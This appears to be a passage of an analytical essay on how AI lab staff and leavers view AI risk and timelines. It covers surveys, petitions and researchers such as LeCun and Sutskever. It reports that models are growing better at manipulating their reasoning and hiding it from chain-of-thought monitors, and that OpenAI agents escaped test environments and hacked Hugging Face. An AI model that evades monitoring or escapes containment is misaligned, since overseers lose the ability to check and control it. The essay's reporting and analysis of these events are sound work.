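Seventy-six people added comments, all in a personal capacity. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI's possible effects to those of electricity and wanted people to introduce it deliberately. Since people with such different concerns could sign the same request, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many share Gao's fear of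 extinction.

Schulman said he had signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Kuran's subjects lack common knowledge because each privately doubts the official line but assumes that the others believe it. A letter can create common knowledge without changing anyone's opinion, because an engineer who sees a thousand names learns that speaking up will not make them look eccentric. The July letter may have made some of the people who agreed with Coxon in September bolder, although events that summer had given them other reasons.

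Schulman and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in 2024, and Leike criticised the company sharply on his way out. In 2026 both signed the same text as Pachocki and Chen, who had stayed. Some of OpenAI's best-known former employees and its most senior scientists therefore agree on the general danger of automated AI research. The text was too general to show whether they also agree about how OpenAI treated its safety teams in 2024.

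### What share of staff signed

To turn 1,171 signatures into a share, one needs to know how many people could have signed, and there is no published breakdown of the signatories by lab. They also come from smaller companies, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. For all the companies together, the share depends heavily on whom one counts:

| Assumed number of eligible staff | Share who signed |
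|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 20,000 | 6% |

The lower assumptions might suit a count of researchers and engineers, and the higher ones a count that includes sales, legal and office staff. Under all three assumptions, most eligible people did not sign within the first two days. For comparison, about 730 OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. They had jobs and equity to protect, so we can't conclude that they cared more about Altman than AI staff care about losing control of AI.

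It is hard to know why other employees didn't sign. Some probably thought the danger was exaggerated, some may never have seen the letter, and others dislike public petitions or don't trust the US government with the task. Someone who wanted AI development to stop at once might have found the request too weak. The signatures therefore give a minimum for the number of staff willing to express concern under their own names, and many times more could be concerned.

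An exact percentage for each lab would be useful but hard to compare. If 30% of Anthropic's staff had signed and 10% of Meta's, the gap could partly reflect how worried people were and partly how clearly their bosses had approved.

### Pachocki, Clark and Ball

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) went further than the July letter. The essay appeared on OpenAI's website on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

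He also gave a technical reason for his concern that was awkward for his employer. OpenAI checks whether its models behave as intended mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. To keep this reasoning honest, the company tries not to reward or penalise it during training. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's evaluations showed the method becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning.

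Pachocki, who runs OpenAI's research, published an essay on the company's own site that disclosed bad news about its safety methods. Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A former employee who revealed the same information might have been called a whistleblower. Pachocki could hardly have published it against the company's wishes, so the essay shows that OpenAI will sometimes disclose such news. A junior researcher with the same data would still have needed the company's approval to publish it.

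His concern seems to be older than the essay. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them reasoning models would work. They stayed at the office, he wrote, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". He wrote this three years later and may remember the night as more solemn than it was. If he remembers it correctly, he had serious private thoughts about AI's progress for years, stayed at the company, and became much more outspoken when its position allowed it.

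Pachocki also explained why he keeps going. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them for defence against other AI. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. This is close to the reasoning Samuel Marks described at Anthropic, which Coxon had stopped accepting. On the day of the essay, OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and by mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI, at the prices outside customers pay. Constantin remarked that the case for a slowdown had been published at the same time as the numbers against it.

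Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, sounded less certain. A few hours before Coxon's posts, he wrote on X, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He said that he wasn't sure, but that it would be good to know what a successful pace would look like. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reprinted the post. Clark can't have been responding to Coxon, and "for the first time" suggests that he had not been hiding this worry for years. Like Coxon, he had apparently changed his mind in the summer of 2026. When people who leave and people who stay become alarmed at about the same time, the most likely cause is something both could see, such as the faster progress or the escaped models.

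Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He also told Axios that OpenAI's lack of a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents was "the big issue", though he added that other companies lacked one too. OpenAI said it was working on a policy. Current employees can evidently criticise their employer's conduct on the record, at least when they are senior, the criticism is mild, and the company already plans to fix the problem.

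Outsiders have reason to ask whether such statements match what the companies do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, though Pachocki had just argued for safety standards that auditors could enforce. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced support for four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments. It also said it would promote international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Bores's criticism concerns OpenAI's policy, and Pachocki, its chief scientist, may be sincere even if the company's lobbyists pursue something else.

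Below that level, reporters have mostly had to rely on unnamed people. A staff member at a leading AI company told CNN that fears about what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night. A researcher who had recently left another company said that the subject came up constantly at Silicon Valley parties, and that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That may well be right, though "some chance" could mean as little as 1%. A majority of the wider field would have said the same, since the typical machine-learning researcher in the 2022 AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%.

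The researcher also suggested that staff were speaking up that September because their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more research and companies need fewer human researchers. An employer that can replace its researchers with its own models has less to fear from their leaving and so, on Hirschman's account, less reason to listen to them. If staff believe this, they have a reason to speak now, even if they are no more worried than they were a year ago.

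### How surveys reach people who sign nothing

Letters and posts come from people who chose to write them, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask, and respondents can answer without their employer finding out. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

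To survey industry staff, the researchers ranked companies by the computing power behind their models and, separately, by their models' scores on public leaderboards. They invited randomly chosen research and engineering staff from the top companies on each list, and added a second pool from heavily funded private AI companies. They sent 454 invitations to the first pool and 1,755 to the second, and some people were in both. Thirty people finished the survey, and 27 of them met the researchers' criteria.

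The response rate was about 1.4%. The survey took about eight hours and paid $100 an hour, while the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report works out to roughly $270 an hour. People who accept such an offer are probably more interested in forecasting, or less busy, than their colleagues. The researchers could correct the economists' answers for differences between those who replied and those who did not, but the industry group was too small for this. They warned that the group's results may not hold for the industry as a whole.

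Most of the published results also group the 27 industry staff with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, called "rapid" progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Group | People in final sample | Average probability of rapid progress by 2030 | Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
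|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 52 | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI experts gave rapid AI progress a slightly higher probability than economists did, and a lower one than the public did. Their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. The groups differed most on long-run growth if AI improved rapidly, which the AI experts expected to be considerably faster.

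People disagreed far more within each group than between groups. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of slow progress between 16.5% and 60%, so it is hard to predict what someone expects just from the fact that they work in AI.

Karger and colleagues also tested an argument by Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025. He had suggested that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Among the experts surveyed, most of the long-run disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

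If many AI staff held much more extreme views than they could express in public, an anonymous survey should have revealed some of those views. It found none, but this is only weak evidence against the silence explanation as it applies to timelines, because few of the respondents can have come from frontier labs and the questions were about growth and jobs. Someone can expect 2.5% growth until 2030 and still think that AI might kill everyone in 2035.

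### A median of 2050 for AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month, as well as superforecasters and the public. In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is more than twenty years later than the dates Kokotajlo's group was giving, but the question was unusually demanding.

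LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is easier to satisfy because a system could meet it while still losing to good professionals in several occupations.

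The date was also conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median forecast gave this an 80% chance. If it did happen, experts put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the two answers gives a rough estimate without the condition:

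chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

On the same basis, the chance by 2039 is 20%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the median without the condition is around 2057. This is approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate questions. Panel members may also need years to agree that AGI has arrived, which would push the date later.

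Two months earlier, the panel had answered a shorter version of Karger's survey. The median probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 was 23% among industry and policy experts, 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. These differences were small compared with the disagreement within each group, and the industry and policy experts gave the same median forecast for growth in 2030 as the economists.

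The panel has been too cautious about at least one thing. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Lab staff who expect faster progress than the panel may therefore be better informed, rather than selected for enthusiasm, but one test is weak evidence for either explanation.

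### Leavers and stayers in the same survey

Neither programme isolates the frontier labs. Of the 76 industry experts who completed LEAP's first three waves, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is a chip company. Even if those 20 had been chosen at random and half of them held a view, the share among all their colleagues could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. LEAP's industry experts also have a median of 9,100 citations to their research, so they are unlikely to resemble the typical engineer at a lab.

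Neither programme compares people who left a lab with people who stayed. The AI Impacts and AI Digest surveys don't either, and no other published survey appears to. The closest thing to a comparison is a handful of individual cases, such as Coxon and his former colleagues.

A small survey could show a lot about stayers if nearly everyone answered. If 50 randomly chosen staff at each of the two hypothetical labs all replied, about 15 would be alarmed at the divided lab and about 45 at the alarmed one. But if 10% of the divided lab's alarmed staff replied and only 2% of the others did, the researchers would hear from 30 alarmed people and 14 others, and would conclude that 68% of the lab was alarmed when the true figure is 30%. A bias of that size would be easy to miss with a response rate like the 1.4% that Karger and colleagues got from industry staff.

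Comparing leavers with stayers is harder. In the divided lab, 46% of the year's leavers are alarmed, compared with 28% of those who remain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need answers from roughly 105 people in each group. Only 130 people leave the lab in a year, so about four in five of them would have to reply, including those who left quietly for a better job and don't much want to discuss their old employer. Surveying many more stayers would lower the required response rate. Combining several years of leavers would too, but views have been changing so quickly that people who left in 2024 and 2026 may not belong in the same group.

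## Yann LeCun and others who left because they doubt current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 after about 12 years because he thought the industry was building the wrong kind of AI. Smith (2025) relayed the first reports of his plans in November. LeCun doubts that anyone will reach human-level AI within five years and does not worry about extinction, so his departure helps test whether only people alarmed about AI leave labs.

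LeCun now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company that builds world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In June it had roughly a dozen staff and no product.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

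A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun explained what he thinks is wrong with this in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

The method suits text because the vocabulary is finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 probabilities at each step. Video is much harder, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, could take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Developers have found ways to generate video without listing the possibilities, but LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort, because much of the next frame can't be worked out from the previous ones.

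LeCun also argues that language models can't plan properly. A person carrying a full cup can imagine what would happen if they turned sharply, and decide not to. A pure language model, in his view, produces an answer without searching for a good one. Some developers have a model write many answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he accepts is a primitive kind of search.

His remaining complaint is about cost. Developers pay experts to write good answers and train the model on them, but those answers can't cover every question people might ask, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail on an unusual version of a simple question.

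These objections apply best to a "pure" language model. By 2026 the leading labs were selling models that also wrote out long chains of reasoning, used tools, and had been trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that writing out the reasoning was "a very, very inefficient way" of making such systems approach reasoning. That is a weaker claim than saying they can't reason at all, and it leaves open whether enough computing power could make up for the inefficiency.

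### What his joint-embedding approach does instead

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It has two main parts. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor then takes the representation of the present, together with an action if there is one, and predicts the representation of what comes next. Training tries to make this quantity small:

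error = distance between predictor(encoder(present), action) and encoder(future)

The system doesn't have to generate the future frame. If someone knocks a glass off a table, the representation can record that the glass will fall and probably break, without recording where each splinter lands. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

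The system can reduce its error to zero without learning anything, because an encoder that gives the same numbers for every video makes prediction trivial. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive methods, one family of remedies, also give the system examples that don't match the real data and train it to produce a high error for those.

With a good world model, a system can plan by optimisation. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends nearest the goal. In principle, it could do this in situations that were not in its training data.

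Nobody has yet shown that LeCun's approach can compete with language models at general tasks. In May 2026, Tech Times described two papers from his circle, one containing a mathematical proof about the approach and the other testing existing world models and finding them brittle. As he was leaving Meta, LeCun said that early "baby" versions of his system should be ready within a year and full-scale ones a few years after that, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that there might be an obstacle nobody had seen.

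### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun often defends learning from video with a piece of arithmetic. He went through it on stage in Paris in July, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the figures:

- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet.
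- A child's vision by the age of four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes.

A four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models. From this, LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

LeCun's comparison is in bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of a child's view of the living room is almost identical to the next, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few megabytes. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data and grow up just as intelligent. LeCun could fairly reply that they still explore the physical world by touch and movement, which a chatbot can't do, but that argument doesn't depend on the 115 terabytes. His conclusion also applies less widely than it seems to, because the leading models already learn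 from images as well as text.

### His forecasts, and the mathematics of 2026

LeCun gave his clearest dated forecast in a lecture on 1 April 2026, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years people might at best be convinced they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. His forecast therefore puts human-level intelligence no earlier than about spring 2031. He reasoned that for 70 years AI had turned out harder than researchers expected. At Davos in January he had said that training language models would never get there, according to Fortune (2026). But he told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would eventually match people in every domain.

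At the same time, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was predicting human-level AI in five to ten years. This was compatible with LeCun's forecast, since both allowed for its arrival in 2033. LeCun has not changed his forecast, but by October Hassabis expected human-level AI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

Mathematics was one reason for other people to move. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists the year's results: in May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős; in September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics; and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a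 programming language that lets a computer check each step. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two leading Lean organisations confirmed it the next day.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) turned the insult "stochastic parrots" back on the people who used it. The phrase dates from 2021 and describes language models that string words together without understanding them. LeCun was never quite that dismissive. He calls language models useful but disputes that they lead to human-level intelligence.

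LeCun addressed the maths results in Seoul on 12 October, after the Navier-Stokes proof and more than five weeks before the Riemann one. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which summarised a Korea Herald report, he said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that no robot can do a new task without training, and that no company has built a Level 5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could, though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

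He had already made this argument before October. He told Manyika that a computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can let a system grade itself. But "predictable" is a strange word for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. In a Big Technology Podcast interview in the first half of 2025, he had also dismissed the idea of a "country of genius in a data center", a hope popular at the labs, as "complete BS". That now looks like a bad prediction, at least in mathematics.

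LeCun's argument is hard to test with computer tasks, because he can always attribute an AI's success to the task being predictable. Physical tasks would be a fairer test. A robot that could cook dinner in a kitchen it had never seen would be strong evidence against him if a language model controlled it, and evidence for him if a world model like his did.

LeCun may also be right about robots and still be wrong about how soon AI changes the world. Kokotajlo's group forecasts automated AI research, which consists largely of writing code, running experiments on computers and reading the results. A system could probably do this without being able to predict how a glass falls. LeCun would say that research takes planning, which he thinks language models do badly, so the disagreement is about how much research they can do while planning inefficiently.

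### What he means by "zero concerns"

In October, LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents going rogue, including OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face in July. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, combined the two remarks, while Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, kept them separate.

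LeCun blamed the incidents on people. He said the agents had done what their developers asked, and the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". That may be a good explanation of how the models got out, but it is an odd reason to have no concerns. If the most experienced developers in the world can't build a secure container for today's models, they may not manage it for more capable ones. He also has no inside knowledge of the incident, since he never worked at OpenAI.

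LeCun would probably see little danger even if his timeline were shorter, because he thinks people will remain in charge of AI systems much as a professor directs a research student. He called Amodei and Altman's talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", whereas a common suspicion is that such talk helps sell products.

### What he said at Meta and what waited until he left

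LeCun argued against language models for years before he left Meta. In 2022, soon after publishing the paper that introduced his own approach, he told ZDNET that the methods his peers were pursuing were "necessary but not sufficient" (*Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*). *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him repeating his doubts in 2024. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a 2025 interview in which he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI and advised researchers not to work on them. In July 2025, while still at Meta, he defended calling language models a "dead end", according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

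All this time Meta was spending heavily on its own language models, so LeCun didn't have to leave to call them a dead end. The idea that employees keep quiet until they leave fails for his forecasts even more clearly than for Kokotajlo's.

LeCun did face some pressure. In his parting interview with the Financial Times, he said he was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including his new boss, Alexandr Wang, would prefer him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end. LeCun said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong", and that staying had become "politically difficult". A Turing Award winner with a professorship at New York University can resist such pressure more easily than a junior engineer.

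His criticism of Meta's conduct, by contrast, came out only as he was leaving. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Around the turn of the year, when Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* called him Meta's "outgoing" chief AI scientist, he said the team had used different versions of the model on different tests to get better scores. He also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

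LeCun's claim that Meta fudged Llama 4's benchmarks has less weight than a first-hand report of misconduct, because outsiders had accused Meta of much the same thing within days of the release and LeCun said he had done almost no work on the company's language models since the first Llama. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a short news summary, notes that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed the differences to the cloud services running the model. Still, a chief scientist was confirming what his own company had denied, and he did so after deciding to leave. Kokotajlo also held back his public criticism until after he left.

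LeCun described Meta's new AI recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", meaning wholly committed to large language models. He disagreed with them, but his description fits the short timeline that Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave in July 2026. LeCun's views on timelines therefore differed from those of the colleagues he left, which is consistent with the selection explanation, but they differed in the opposite direction from Coxon's.

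Olson (2025) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that a scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough "probably won't last long" at a company trying to catch up. This is close to Schneider's model of people leaving organisations they don't fit, but LeCun stayed at Meta for 12 years and had been voicing this view publicly since at least 2022. He became a misfit without changing his opinion, when Meta spent some $14 billion on a deal that brought in Wang and put Wang above him.

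Some people at rival labs share part of LeCun's view. According to IT之家, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy wrote a paper arguing that language models lack the creative leap of a human genius and need simulated physical experience. Like LeCun before 2025, he could say so while employed at a lab.

### Sutskever, Karpathy, Silver and Tworek

Several other well-known researchers have left frontier labs and expressed doubts about current methods, though the doubts were not always why they left.

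Ilya Sutskever is the most surprising doubter, because he did more than almost anyone to persuade OpenAI that bigger models would be better. When he resigned in May 2024, he said he was confident that the company would build AGI. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised to build nothing else before a safe superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was over and the age of research had returned. He said current models generalise far worse than people do. He expected scaling to keep producing improvements, but thought something important would still be missing. He still expected a system that could learn as well as a human in five to 20 years.

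Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, left for the second time in February 2024, saying that no particular event or drama had caused it, and started an education company. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that AI agents still lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning from what they did. He added on X that this estimate was five to ten times more pessimistic than what one would hear at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with the growing number of sceptics.

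David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with Richard Sutton in 2025 while still at the lab, he argued that AI was running out of useful human data and would have to learn from its own experience. He left early in 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue that approach. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

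| | Doubt about current methods | Forecast | When he voiced the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Language models can't reach human level | Not before about 2031 | From 2022, at Meta |
| Ilya Sutskever | Scaling helps, but something important is missing | About 2030 to 2045 | Mostly after leaving OpenAI |
| Andrej Karpathy | Agents can't yet learn continually | About 2035 | Mostly after leaving OpenAI |
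| David Silver | Human data is running out | No date in the essay | In 2025, at Google DeepMind |

Someone can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI without believing that AGI is far away. Sutskever doubts the methods but allows for AGI by 2030. Silver doubts that human data will be enough, but he writes excitedly in his essay about what will replace it. A person can also believe that today's methods will work and still expect slow progress because of shortages of chips and electricity. Only LeCun and Karpathy combine doubts about the methods with a forecast that most people at the labs would call late.

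Even Karpathy's decade is about 15 years sooner than 2050, the median date that the LEAP panel of experts gave, though the panel used an unusually demanding definition of AGI. Someone who leaves a lab because colleagues seem too optimistic may still be more optimistic than the wider field, as one would expect if labs mostly hire people who believe in AGI.

Sutskever's and Karpathy's forecasts date from before the mathematical results of 2026, so either man may have revised his since. Neither is known to have voiced such doubts publicly while he was at OpenAI, which could mean that they were keeping quiet. Sutskever more likely changed his mind. Scaling had been working very well until about the time he left, and he had little reason to hide believing that OpenAI needed new ideas, since finding them was his job.

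### A rival approach is easier to fund if the main one looks limited

Most of these researchers have something to sell. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs raise their prices. The headline described him as "also selling the alternative".

LeCun has a financial incentive to persuade investors that language models won't reach human-level AI first. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70% chance that they will, and that AMI Labs would then be worthless. If LeCun persuades the investor that the chance is only 40%, the chance that AMI Labs' shares are worth anything rises from 30% to 60%. The shares are then worth twice as much to the investor, though AMI Labs hasn't built anything. The incentive is stronger because the company's full-scale systems are several years away, so it needs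 its rivals to be slow.

Before AMI Labs launched, Fortune (2025) wrote that its fundraising would show whether the biggest names could get premium valuations "without proven commercial traction". The fundraising showed that they could. Brown University's account of the April lecture described the billion dollars AMI Labs raised as a sign that investors were "coming around" to LeCun's point of view. That may be right, but venture investors back many companies that they expect to fail, and some of them presumably own shares in the labs that LeCun says are wasting their money.

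LeCun didn't form his opinion because of money, since he published it three years before he had a company. Money doesn't seem to have made him more extreme either. He called the labs' hopes "complete BS" while at Meta and used the same words at Brown, when his company had a billion dollars in funding. The evidence that money didn't influence Sutskever is weaker, because he already had a start-up that claimed to know a better way when his doubts became public.

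People at the labs have the opposite incentive, and a bigger one, since their equity is worth most if language models keep improving. Hardly anyone who knows the subject well has no stake in it, so a listener can't simply trust the people without one. The most useful views are from founders who wrote them down before they had a company, as LeCun and Silver did.

Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he left Brown University, rather than a frontier lab, to start Overworld, a world-model company, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He said in June that the field had passed the point of doing fundamental research on language models, and that "Now it's just applications." His doubts suggest that people can become sceptical of current methods without working at a frontier lab. They also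 show how quickly such scepticism can become outdated, since the Navier-Stokes proof came about three months later.

### Why long timelines draw less notice

LeCun gets plenty of attention, but he is not a typical sceptic, since he has a Turing Award and insults people by name. Coxon was almost unknown when his resignation drew a huge audience. Someone equally obscure who announced that AGI was 20 years off would probably not get a hundredth of that audience.

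Researchers who leave because they doubt current methods get less attention than those who warn of danger, partly because a prediction of slow progress gives politicians and the public nothing to act on. Someone who thinks a lab's plan will merely fail also has no moral reason to resign in protest. They can stay for the salary or leave for a start-up, which the press covers as business news about a funding round.

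This affects whether the two kinds of departure balance out. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 expect AGI in three years, 600 in eight and 200 in 13. In one year, 20% of the short- and long-timeline groups leave, compared with 5% of the middle group. Of those who leave, 20% of the short-timeline group speak publicly, compared with 5% of the long-timeline group and 2% of the middle group.

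| | Expect AGI in 3 years | In 8 years | In 13 years | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 200 | 600 | 200 | 8 years |
| Leavers | 40 | 30 | 40 | 8 years |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 5.2 years |

When people at both extremes are more likely to leave, their views cancel out, so the leavers expect AGI in eight years on average, just as the staff do. But the leavers' views are more spread out, with 73% holding one of the extreme views, compared with 40% of the staff. An outsider who listened to all the leavers would get the date about right but would think the lab was bitterly divided, when most people in it held a moderate view.

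The average is wrong only because leavers with long timelines speak less often. If they spoke as often as leavers with short timelines, it would return to eight years. The real imbalance may be smaller than in this example, since founders of rival companies have a commercial reason to talk. The two groups also offset each other only if they left the same lab, or labs with similar staff, so LeCun's departure from Meta can't correct the impression that Coxon gave of Anthropic.

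Views at the invented lab are slightly more uniform at the end of the year. Of the 890 people who remain, 36% hold an extreme view, down from 40%, and on average they still expect AGI in eight years.
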